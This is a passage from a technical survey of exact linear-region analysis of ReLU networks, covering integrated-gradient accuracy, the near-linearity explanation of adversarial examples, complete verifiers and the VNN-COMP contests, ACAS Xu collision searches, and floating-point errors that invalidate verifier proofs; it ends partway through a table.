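Some of that certainty extends to inputs beside the line, within the linear regions that the line crosses. The distance from a point on the line to the nearest place where any unit switches can be calculated from the units' inputs before the ReLU. It is the smallest value, over all units, of the size of that input divided by the rate at which it changes in its steepest direction. Within that distance, the network's output follows the same linear formula as at that point.

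The distance is usually small. Hanin and Rolnick measured it at 10,000 random points in networks trained on handwritten digits. The average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. For 300 neurons, that would be between 0.001 and 0.005 on the scale of the network's inputs. The network's answer may well stay the same beyond that distance, but analysis along the line no longer proves that it does.

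The claim of more confidence is justified for the plotted plane because any connected region that the rays and arcs miss must fit between two neighbouring rays and two neighbouring arcs. The infinite number of points on each line doesn't justify it, since those points still fill none of the plane's area. The rays spread out with distance, so the cells between them get wider. If the rays are one degree apart, the gap between them is about 17 feet at a distance of 1,000 feet and 175 feet at 10,000.

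Sotoudeh and Thakur also say that the method improves confidence in the safety and accuracy of the network itself, but their map supports this claim much less well. It mainly revealed unexpected behaviour, which is a reason to trust this network less. Adding more lines to the map narrows the gaps within its plane but cannot reveal a pocket that occurs only at another heading or speed.

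## Image classifiers: gradients and adversarial directions measured along exact lines

Some questions about image classifiers concern one particular line through the input space, and exact analysis of that line can answer them, even though no single line or plane can represent a space with thousands of dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur studied two such questions: how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, and whether a network is nearly linear between a photograph and an altered copy that it misclassifies.

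### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a score measures how fast the score changes as each input changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that it can understate how much a pixel matters. A score can level off, so a pixel that did a lot to raise it may have a gradient of zero at the actual photograph.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image that carries no information, usually an all-black one, and brightens it steadily into the photograph. If x is the photograph, x′ the baseline and F the score, pixel i receives

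(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x.

Added over all pixels, these attributions equal F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the score.

Programs usually estimate the average gradient along a line from evenly spaced samples. For a piecewise-linear network, they can compute it exactly by averaging the gradients of the linear pieces, weighted by length. The gradient is constant within each piece because no unit switches on or off there. This works for the network's raw scores, but not for the probabilities that many classifiers compute from them, because those vary nonlinearly within a piece.

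A network with two inputs, a and b, shows the calculation. Let its score be

F = ReLU(a − 0.5) + b − ReLU(b − 0.5),

and let the line run from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On the first half of the line both units are off and F = b. On the second half both are on and F = a. Each input therefore has a gradient of 1 on half the line and 0 on the other half, and receives exactly 0.5.

| Method | Attribution to a | Attribution to b | Total |
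|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the end point only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left sum (samples at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Right sum (samples at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Trapezoidal rule (average of the two sums) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every row has the correct total, even where the split between a and b is wrong. The example is contrived so that the score rises at a constant rate along the whole line, so a plot of it would have no bend at 0.5. ExactLine still puts a breakpoint there because it marks the points where units switch. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that integrated gradients need this stricter division, in which no unit switches within a piece. A score can be straight along the line while its gradient with respect to individual pixels changes.

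### How far off the samples were

Sundararajan and his co-authors found that 20 to 300 samples usually bring the result within 5 per cent. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to roughly the right total, and to take more samples if they do not.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this advice on the three CIFAR-10 networks whose timings appeared earlier. For each test photograph, they computed the exact attributions against a black baseline and compared them with attributions computed from enough samples to make the total approximately right. The sampled attributions were off by 24 to 45 per cent on average, probably because errors in different pixels can cancel out in the total, as they do in the table above.

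They also measured how many samples it takes to come within 5 per cent of the exact attributions. To rule out chance agreement, they required the error to stay that low with as many as five more samples.

| Network | Error with the recommended number of samples | Pieces per line | Left sum | Right sum | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
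| Large | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The last three columns give the average number of samples needed. All of these averages lie between 20 and 300, so the range that Sundararajan and his co-authors suggested was reasonable for these networks. Their check on the total was the weak part of their advice, because it let users stop too early. The averages somewhat understate the number of samples needed, because they leave out images that needed more than 1,000.

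The trapezoidal rule needed 33 and 39 per cent fewer samples than the left sum on the smaller networks, and 17 per cent fewer on the large one. A left sum uses each sampled gradient until the next sample, so it registers every breakpoint late, by half the spacing on average. A right sum registers them early by the same amount. The trapezoidal rule averages the two sums, which largely cancels these errors.

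The trapezoidal rule is not always better than the left sum. An anonymous reviewer of Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper had asked whether it was, since the exact calculation would then have revealed nothing new. If a breakpoint falls just before a sample, the left sum is almost exact, while the trapezoidal rule places the change half a spacing too early. For every network they tested, Sotoudeh and Thakur found images on which the trapezoidal rule was less accurate. They still recommend it as the default, and their 2021 paper on SyReNN reports that their result led to its adoption in the official code for integrated gradients.

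Without an exact value, a tester can compare a sampled result only with one from a larger sample. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) chose 128 samples for AlexNet, an older image classifier, by comparing the results with those from 300 samples. That comparison shows where extra samples stop making much difference, but it cannot detect an error that remains at 300. Exact attributions require one gradient per piece, or about 14,000 for one photograph in the large network. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore suggest computing exact attributions on a test set beforehand and using the results to choose a sample size.

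It is unclear how much the errors matter to someone looking at a picture of the attributions. The same pixels could still stand out despite an average error of 25 per cent. Another reviewer wanted evidence that exact attributions give better pictures of which pixels matter, and the paper has none. Even exact attributions depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and his co-authors mention random noise as another reasonable choice for images, which would give a different line and different attributions.

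### Why an average tolerates missed pieces

In the small network, 137 samples can land in at most 137 of the 2,583 pieces, so at least 94 per cent of the pieces contain no sample. In the large network, at least 98 per cent contain none. The attributions are still within 5 per cent of their exact values, because each piece's gradient is weighted by the piece's length. For example, if a pixel's gradient is ten times its average over the line in a piece that covers a thousandth of the line, leaving that piece out changes the pixel's attribution by only about 1 per cent.

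A sample size that works well for integrated gradients can be far too small for mapping decision regions on the same line, because a pocket that no sample hits is missed entirely. A pocket that covers a thousandth of the line would usually fall between 137 evenly spaced samples. The gap between two neighbouring samples contains about 19 pieces on average, and the network could give a different answer somewhere among them.

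### The near-linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that make a network give a wrong answer, work because networks are too linear. When these inputs were first found, many had suspected that deep networks were too irregular.

If a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01, then shifting every input by 0.01, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by about 0.31. Each shift adds only 0.0001. If the signs of the shifts were random, most of their effects would cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.006.

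The fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a neural network. It computes the gradient of the training loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss:

altered image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

Goodfellow and his colleagues computed one gradient for each image of a handwritten digit and used it to shift every pixel by up to a quarter of its range. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images. The researchers took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that the network behaves almost linearly around an image.

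Sotoudeh and Thakur also plotted the ten scores for a single digit along the attack line. They called the scores "conspicuously piecewise linear" and concluded that wrong answers occur in broad stretches of the line, "not in fine pockets". A plot of one digit is weak evidence for a general claim about pockets. They could have tested the claim by counting how often the answer changes along the exact line between an image and its altered copy, but they counted linear pieces instead.

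### Pieces between an image and its attack

Sotoudeh and Thakur read the hypothesis as assuming that an image and its altered copy lie in the same linear region. They ran ExactLine on the segment between the two and divided the number of linear pieces by the segment's length to get a density. For comparison, they did the same for a random change of equal size.

The altered copies lay many pieces away from the originals. The attack direction was also denser than the random one, with a median ratio of 1.36 for the normally trained MNIST network and 1.78 for the CIFAR-10 network. In one example, the classification of a bird photograph changes to "cat" along the attack line, which has a density of 213. The random line has a density of 129, and the network still classifies the altered photograph at its far end as a "bird".

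Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, in which case a weaker form of the hypothesis would still hold. To check this, they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece of the attack line, weighting each difference by the length of the piece. The average difference was more than 250 per cent. They concluded that their results falsify the fundamental assumption behind the linear explanation.

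The results rule out a single linear region, but Goodfellow and his co-authors did not claim there was one. Their own plot showed a line with visible bends. Their argument depends on the score continuing to move in roughly the predicted direction as the image changes, which it can do across many linear pieces. For example, a score whose slope alternates a hundred times between 0.99 and 1.01 has a hundred pieces but is practically a straight line.

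The higher density of pieces in the attack direction is weaker evidence than it looks. The network responds strongly to changes in that direction, and the inputs to its units probably change faster too, so more of them cross zero over the same distance. For the weighted sum above, the attack changes the score about 55 times as much as a random change of the same size. The 36 or 78 per cent increase in the number of pieces is small by comparison.

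The 250 per cent figure is stronger evidence, but it measures change in the whole gradient, which has one component per pixel. The change in score along the attack line depends only on one weighted sum of those components. In the two-input example above, the gradient changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0) halfway along the line, a change of 141 per cent of its original length. Yet the score rises at a constant rate, so the gradient at the start predicts its final value exactly. Changes in the components are unlikely to cancel so exactly in a real network. A better test would compare the change in score that the first gradient predicts with the actual change, but Sotoudeh and Thakur do not report this comparison.

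### What the number of pieces measures

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of pieces with a more direct measure of curvature, the area between a score's graph along a segment and the straight line joining the graph's two ends. This area is zero if the graph is straight, however many pieces it has.

They applied both measures to 1,024 closed paths, each linking a training photograph to copies of it shifted by a few pixels. The measures hardly agreed on which paths were most curved. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the orderings were identical, ranged from −0.15 to 0.27 across their networks and training conditions.

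They also trained networks on partly random labels, which forces a network to learn a more irregular function. The area increased on nearly every path in both designs they tried. The number of pieces increased on most paths in ResNet18 but decreased on nearly every path in VGG8. Experiments by Qi and colleagues, which also used random labels, are consistent with these results.

As Gamba and colleagues made ResNet18 wider, the number of pieces kept rising. The area also rose at first, but fell once the network was large enough to fit all its training labels. The largest networks therefore had more pieces than some smaller ones but were straighter along these paths.

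None of these paths led to adversarial examples, so the experiments do not show that a network's output is nearly linear along attack lines. But they do show that counting the linear pieces along a line is not enough to tell. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), which measures how densely linear regions lie around a dataset, assumes that neighbouring regions never have exactly the same slope. This is true of almost every network, but the differences in slope can be tiny, so an output with many pieces can still be nearly linear.

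### Robustly trained networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur also counted pieces in networks trained to resist attacks by two methods, PGD and DiffAI. PGD training uses images altered by an attack that takes several gradient steps, while DiffAI uses bounds on the network's scores over a neighbourhood of each image. The table gives the median number of pieces in a normally trained network divided by the number in a robustly trained one, so a value above 1 means robust training reduced the count.

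| Images and direction | Normal ÷ DiffAI | Normal ÷ PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attack | 3.05 | 0.88 |
| MNIST, random | 2.50 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, attack | 3.37 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 3.43 | 1.51 |

They summarise this as up to five times fewer pieces, and conclude that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear. The factor of five is close to the upper quartile of the ratios across attack lines for DiffAI on CIFAR-10, which was 4.94. The typical reduction with DiffAI was about threefold. With PGD it was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST the PGD network typically had more pieces than the normal one. The conclusion therefore holds for DiffAI on both datasets, but for PGD only on CIFAR-10.

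DiffAI may reduce the number of pieces because it rewards tight bounds on the network's scores. These bounds usually become looser when a unit could be either on or off within the neighbourhood, so the training discourages units from switching near the training images. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network more robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or something else causes both.

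A robust network can have fewer linear pieces even if, as Goodfellow and his co-authors argue, networks are fooled because they are too linear. Their argument depends on many small slopes adding up, and a network can be linear around an image without being steep. If its scores are constant there, it has only one piece and no small change can fool it. They note that a deep network can be constant near its training images and still give different answers to different images, which a purely linear model cannot do.

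## From a picture to a guarantee over every input

Exact analysis along lines and planes shows what a network does only on those slices of the input space. A safety argument may require ruling out a pocket anywhere in a box, which is the set of all input combinations within given ranges. Three methods can do this, but each lacks some advantage of exact analysis along lines.

| Method | Inputs covered | What drives the cost | Kind of answer |
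|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lines | every point on the chosen lines | how often the network bends along a line | a map of the answers on those lines |
| Samples plus a bound on how fast scores change | a ball around each sample | the number of inputs and the distance to the boundary | a proof inside the balls, nothing outside them |
| Rounding the inputs before they reach the network | every input | the number of rounded combinations | a full list of answers, but for a changed system |
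| Complete verifier | every input in a stated box | the number of units that can switch inside the box | a proof or a counterexample for one question |

### Samples plus a bound on how fast scores change

Suppose that at some sampled input the best score exceeds the runner-up by m, and that the gap between any two scores changes by at most L per unit of distance. Another answer can then win only at a distance of at least m/L, so the network gives the same answer throughout the ball of radius m/L around the sample. If a finite set of these balls covers the whole box, we know the network's answer at every input in it.

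The small network with a pocket between 0.425 and 0.435 shows how this works. At all 51 points of the grid that missed the pocket, B's score is 0.5 below A's, and B's score never changes faster than 100 per unit. Each point therefore guarantees answer A for 0.005 on either side. The guarantee from 0.42 ends at 0.425 and the one from 0.44 begins at 0.435, so the undecided stretch between them is exactly the pocket. The other 49 gaps in the grid each have an undecided stretch of the same width but no pocket. The bound therefore gives the tester 50 stretches where a pocket could be, without showing which of them contains one.

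L has to be calculated from the network's weights, not estimated from samples. B's score is the same at every point on that grid, so an estimate from the samples would put L at zero and wrongly rule out the pocket. A safe value is easy to calculate by adding the absolute values of the units' slopes. The three units contribute slopes of 1, −2 and 1, which gives 4, or 400 after the factor of 100. This sum ignores that the slopes partly cancel, so it is four times the true value, and the tester needs four times as many points. In a deep network, overestimates like this multiply from layer to layer. The exact L is the steepest slope in any linear region, but a network with five inputs can have billions of regions.

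SobolBox, a program by Sarthak Das, samples without such a bound. It spreads points evenly over the box, searches near the most promising points for more extreme scores, and reports that a property holds if the range of scores it has found contains no violation. Das describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The program entered the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, an annual contest for network verification tools. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 55 results from SobolBox that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, against 7 from the other six tools combined. When they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the property by up to a millionth, SobolBox's count rose to 437. Most of that increase comes from borderline cases, but sampling cannot distinguish a property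 that barely holds from one that barely fails.

However many samples the tester takes, some points near a decision boundary stay undecided. Two scores tie on the boundary, so m is zero there, and the ball radius m/L is tiny close to it. A finite number of balls therefore always leaves an uncovered strip along the boundary, and overestimating L makes the strip wider.

A blank strip matters only for some questions. To show that "strong left" never occurs in a box, the tester only needs to show that the score for "strong left" is worse than the best of the other scores everywhere in the box. The boundary between "weak left" and "clear of conflict" can run through the box, as long as "strong left" trails the best score by some minimum amount throughout.

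The number of samples still grows quickly with the number of inputs. With n inputs and a grid spacing of h, the corners of a cell are h√n/2 from its centre, so the balls cover the box only if h is at most 2m/(L√n). The table gives the number of points needed for a box with sides of length 1, if m/L is the same everywhere.

| m/L | One input | Two inputs | Five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 225 | 6.4 million |
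| 0.005 | 100 | 20,164 | 564 billion |

A tester can use fewer points by spacing them widely where the margin is large, but must space them finely near a boundary. Exact analysis along a line finds where the line crosses the boundary, so a small margin requires no extra computation.

### Rounding the inputs first

Sampling cannot check every input because the network accepts infinitely many. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) round each input to one of a finite set of values before it reaches the network. Running the network once on every combination of these values then checks every output the system can produce.

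The input values for the aircraft problem come from an open-source relative of the ACAS Xu table: 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each of the two aircraft, which makes 860,672 combinations. One processor core ran a network with 250 hidden units on all of them in 0.38 seconds, and one with 700 hidden units in 0.87 seconds. At 300 pieces per line, exact analysis of about 2,900 lines through an ACAS Xu network would take a similar number of runs and leave nearly all of the input space unexamined.

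Jia and Rinard compared this with ReluVal, a complete verifier, on one safety property. Only 60 of the combinations fell within that property's input ranges, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal took 0.6 seconds on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger one. Their claimed speed-up of tens of thousands of times therefore holds only for the larger network, and the speed-up for the smaller one is about 300 times. The difference in how the times grow matters more, because with 2.8 times as many units, ReluVal took 275 times as long, while running every combination took little more than twice as long.

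The proof applies to the network with rounding in front of it. The original network may still have pockets between the rounded values, but rounded inputs never land in them. A pocket that contains one of the rounded values gets bigger, because every input that rounds to that value now receives the pocket's answer. The 41 bearings are 9 degrees apart, so at a distance of 10,000 feet a pocket a few feet wide could spread over about 1,600 feet.

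Rounding can also make the answers worse. Jia and Rinard round inputs to a set of values that includes every point in the table, so rounding changes nothing at those points. Their networks chose the same advisory as the table at 96.9 and 98.5 per cent of them. For inputs between those points, they rely on earlier simulations by Julian and his colleagues, in which using the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively. They did not test the rounded networks in simulation themselves.

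The method works only for networks with few inputs. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph could take only two values, there would be 2³⁰⁷² combinations to check. The method also differs from the more common practice of rounding the numbers inside a network to save memory. That kind of rounding makes verification harder. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), it makes verification PSPACE-hard for some kinds of property, whereas verifying ordinary networks is NP-complete, which most theorists believe is easier.

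### Complete verifiers

A complete verifier analyzes the network without changing it. The user states a property, which consists of a range for each input and a condition on the scores. The verifier then searches those ranges for an input that violates the condition. Given enough time, it either finds one or proves that none exists.

The property that Jia and Rinard tested requires the network to advise "strong left" whenever the intruder is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away at a bearing between −0.4 and −0.14 radians, flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, and both aircraft are slow. These inputs form a box that fills about 3 parts in 100 million of the network's input space.

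Kaulen and colleagues note that most of the leading tools combine bounds with splitting. For example, a program can use both to check whether answer B ever wins between 0 and 1 in the small network with the pocket. It first bounds each unit separately. The first unit contributes at most 0.58 to g, the second at most 0 and the third at most 0.56, so B's score is at most 113.5, which is far too loose a bound to rule out a win for B. The program then splits the problem according to whether the second unit is on or off. If it is off, x is at most 0.43, the third unit is off too, and the first contributes at most 0.01. B's score is now at most 0.5, which it reaches at x = 0.43. Running the network there confirms that B wins, so the program returns 0.43 as a counterexample.

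If a bound rules out a violation, the program discards that case. If the bounds remain inconclusive, it keeps splitting the case until every unit is fixed on or off. The network is then affine, and linear programming gives a definite answer. The search therefore always ends, but it can take exponentially long, since 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Good bounds let the program discard most of them in large groups.

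The ACAS Xu test that began with Reluplex in 2017 has 186 questions, because four of its ten properties are applied to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Jia and Rinard report that by 2020 one verifier could settle the four widely applied properties within ten minutes per network, though another property still took 1.7 hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that allows 116 seconds per question, so all 186 fit into six hours.

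The program α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2025 and 2026. On the main set of problems in 2025, it produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, and the organisers found none of them wrong.

The largest network in the 2026 contest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 questions about it range from changes to a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 pixel values. A network's inclusion in the contest does not mean that some tool can answer every question about it. Another set of questions uses two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, which their designers kept shallow and narrow to make verification feasible.

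A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Ladner and colleagues include results for six image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions. It timed out on 14 per cent of questions for one wide network trained to withstand small pixel changes, but on only about 1 per cent for two networks trained to withstand changes four times as large.

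As with ExactLine, a reported violation is easy to check, but a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The contest therefore includes networks with planted violations that ordinary attacks struggle to find. In 2025 every question in that set had a violation, so a claimed proof pointed to a bug in the tool. Independent checks matter more now that AI can write these tools quickly. A team at Stony Brook University used an AI coding assistant to build vibecheck, which took second place in 2026, in two months. Kaulen and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

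### Choosing the question

A verifier checks only the properties that someone thought to specify, and it doesn't show where the network's decision regions lie. For example, one of the ten ACAS Xu properties requires the network to advise some kind of turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A pocket of "strong left" inside a "weak left" region satisfies this property because both are turns, so a network could pass the check without anyone learning that it has such pockets.

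To rule out the pockets, one would have to check that the advisory is "weak left" throughout a particular box. This check only makes sense if the box lies inside the main "weak left" region. If the box crosses the ordinary boundary with "clear of conflict", the verifier will correctly return an uninteresting counterexample. An exact slice helps choose the box, and the verifier can then extend the check to headings and speeds outside the slice.

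The lopsided band behind the ownship raises the question of whether the network treats an intruder on the left as the mirror image of one on the right. Checking this requires comparing two runs of the network, which could not be expressed in the contest's property language until version 2.0, introduced in 2026.

Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest searching lines for counterexamples first and calling the slower verifier only if that search finds none. They offer this as future work and did not test it. Several current tools already begin with a quick search, but they use sampled points or gradient-based attacks instead of lines. Lines would help most where the violating region is thin and the network has few inputs. The planted violations in the contest would be a good test of this idea.

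Other methods approximate the whole set of inputs that lead to a given answer. An inner approximation contains only inputs that certainly give the answer, but may leave some out. An outer approximation contains every input that gives the answer, but may include others. Ruling out "strong left" in a box therefore requires an outer approximation that is empty there. An empty inner approximation doesn't rule it out, since, as Sotoudeh and Thakur point out, the empty set is always a valid inner approximation. Their use of DeepPoly for plotting gave inner approximations, while their polygons gave the exact set on a plane. CORA, one of the contest's tools, uses outer approximations. It repeatedly shrinks a region that is certain to enclose every unsafe input in the box.

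### Controllers that act over time

All these methods examine one decision at a time, but a controller makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur extended their exact polygon analysis to this setting and tried it on three small controllers, for a pendulum, a quadcopter and a satellite.

The network takes the pendulum's angle and angular velocity as input and outputs the acceleration that a motor applies to keep the pendulum upright. The researchers replaced the original network's smooth activations with piecewise-linear ones. Their model of the pendulum's motion is affine, so the step from the current state through the network to the next state is also piecewise linear. The pendulum could start with any angle and angular velocity between −0.35 and 0.35, and they counted it as unsafe once either value left the range from −0.5 to 0.5.

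The program starts with the whole square of starting states and cuts it into polygons on which the step is affine. Applying the step to the corners of each polygon gives the exact set of states one step later. If any part of that set is unsafe, the controller has failed. Otherwise, the program repeats the procedure on the new set. If the new set ever fits inside the set of safe states it came from, the controller is safe for all time, because every later step also stays inside.

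| Controller | Steps completed in an hour, exact polygons | Steps completed in an hour, Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (failure found) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The pendulum's failure appeared at step 51, after about half an hour of computing. No starting state leads to a failure in the first 50 steps, so a test that stopped there would have found no failures even if it had covered every starting state.

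Reluplex was slower mainly because it has to start over on a larger problem for each added step, whereas the polygon method reuses the previous set. The comparison doesn't show how the polygon method would perform against newer verifiers. It also favours the polygon method because all three controllers have only two state variables, the most that method can handle. The failure at step 51 occurred with the altered network in a simplified model, so it may not occur in the original.

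### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

An encounter between two aircraft has too many variables to analyze with polygons. Bak and Tran combined rounding with a search that runs backwards from the collision.

They gave the system every advantage. The sensors are perfect, the ownship obeys each advisory at once and turns precisely, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The network issues a new advisory every second. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the network's range, and ends in a collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. (Aviation experts call this a near mid-air collision.)

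The search first divides all possible collisions into cells, according to the ownship's position relative to the intruder, its heading, both speeds, the last advisory and whether the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other. There are 1,267,200 cells, each 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees wide. For each cell, the program computes exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last turn. The network might not have ordered that turn from those positions, so the program runs it on every rounded state in the earlier set and discards the states where it gives a different advisory. The program then repeats this for the second before. If no states remain, the collisions in that cell cannot happen. If the search gets back to a state where the aircraft are out of range, it has found a complete path from a legitimate start to a collision.

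Such a path is valid for the rounded system but not necessarily for the original one, so Bak and Tran replayed it with the original networks and no rounding. If it no longer ended in a collision, they made the cells smaller and tried again. They proved that this process must eventually produce either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one. It usually produced a collision in under a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

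In one reported encounter, the ownship is already moving away from the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the network turns it back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. Evaluations usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system over many simulations, so a system can do well even if it causes some collisions.

In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before impact, just as the intruder's bearing jumps from −π to π. The two values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

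They also repeated a more conventional test, simulating random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. They ran 150 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 150 million with the altitude difference shrinking.

| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
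| Fastest ownship in a collision from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Earlier evaluations of the networks used 1.5 million encounters. With changing altitude, a batch of that many simulations would find no collisions about 93 per cent of the time. Nearly all the collisions that simulation did find involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. At equal altitude, the slowest intruder in any simulated collision flew at 928 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. The simulations drew every speed and angle evenly from its range, so these rates don't predict how often collisions would happen in real traffic.

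Bak and Tran could prove that the rounded system has no collisions only in a narrower setting, where the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took 32 minutes. It does not carry over to the original networks, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at those speeds can close by up to 2,400 feet in a second, enough to pass right through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time. The time between checks doesn't affect the collisions they found, since each occurs at a moment they checked.

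The method's speed also comes partly from rounding. Bak and Tran compare their method with an earlier analysis of Horizontal CAS, a simpler system, with each aircraft at one fixed speed. The earlier analysis followed encounters forwards, divided the inputs into 74 million parts and took 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran's method took one minute on the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds. But it leaves out sensor errors and slow pilots, which the earlier method can allow for.

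### Odd pockets and clean plots

Whether an advisory is dangerous depends on what happens before and after it. For example, a pocket of "strong left" inside a region of "weak left" might be 150 feet across. An intruder closing at 1,000 feet per second would cross it in 0.15 seconds. The network issues advisories once a second, so most such encounters will pass through the pocket between advisories. If an advisory is issued while the intruder is in the pocket, the ownship turns 3 degrees in that second instead of 1.5, and the next advisory can correct the difference. Some pockets may lie at positions that no encounter reaches. A pocket can still have a lasting effect because the previous advisory determines which of the 45 networks runs next.

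The intruder's heading matters too. The "weak left" band behind the ownship may be harmless if the aircraft have already passed each other, but if the intruder is overtaking from the same position, a left turn could put the ownship in the intruder's path.

A map with no odd features can be just as misleading. In the simplest of Bak and Tran's collisions, the network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, as any reader of the map would want, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way in time. Every advisory on the map could look sensible and the aircraft would still collide, because the system starts to act when the intruder is already too close. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

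## Where exactness ends: rounding errors and networks that are not piecewise linear

The proofs behind ExactLine and SyReNN treat a network as a function of real numbers, with unlimited decimals. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep about seven digits in single precision and sixteen in double precision. After each addition or multiplication, the processor rounds the result to a number it can store. This rounding affects both the analysis and the deployed network.

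In ExactLine, rounding slightly misplaces breakpoints. Sotoudeh and Thakur found these errors small in practice and unlikely to matter. They also consider these errors easier to interpret than those in Reluplex, which arise in the intermediate steps of an optimisation. SyReNN stores polygons by their corners, which rounding also slightly misplaces. If it stored each side as an inequality instead, a small error in the side's direction would cause a larger displacement farther along the side.

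To improve accuracy, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest replacing floating-point numbers with exact fractions, or running the fast version first and confirming its results in higher precision. Adding a safety margin around each polygon is harder, because the padded polygon has a slight thickness in many other dimensions and SyReNN can only cut flat polygons.

### When rounding decides the answer

Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits, and a network picks the answer with the higher score. Answer A has a constant score of 1001. Answer B's score is 1000 plus the outputs of four units, each equal to x. In exact arithmetic, B's score is 1000 + 4x, so the boundary is at x = 0.25. But B's computed score depends on the order of the additions.

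| x | B's true score | Computed, starting from 1000 | Computed, adding the four units first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1000.4 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 0.2 | 1000.8 | 1000 | 1001 |
| 0.3 | 1001.2 | 1000 | 1001 |
| 0.4 | 1001.6 | 1000 | 1002 |
| 0.6 | 1002.4 | 1004 | 1002 |

If the computer starts from 1000 and adds the four units one at a time, each x below 0.5 is rounded away, and A wins until x passes 0.5. If it adds the four units together first, the scores tie for x between about 0.125 and 0.375, and B wins above that. Repeating the analysis in higher precision would confirm the boundary at 0.25, but neither version of the deployed network changes its answer there.

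Single precision has much finer steps, about 0.00006 for numbers near 1000, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. The length of the affected stretch depends on how quickly the difference between the two scores changes along the line. Suppose rounding can shift this difference by up to a millionth in either direction. If the difference changes by 1 from one end of the line to the other, the answer is uncertain on about two millionths of the line. If it changes by only a hundred-thousandth, the answer is uncertain on a fifth of the line.

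A deployed network can also receive only inputs that the computer can store. Near 0.43, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00000003 apart. Exact analysis could find a pocket narrower than this gap that contains no input the network can receive.

### False proofs about deployed networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs where rounding makes a verifier's proof false. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on image classifiers trained to resist small changes. For each photograph, they adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove that no change up to a given size would alter the label. Within that range, they found the image closest to getting a different label, then made tiny random changes to its pixels.

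They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the deployed network misclassified although MIPVerify had proved that no such image existed.

| How the software computes convolutions | False proofs, MNIST (of 32) | False proofs, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
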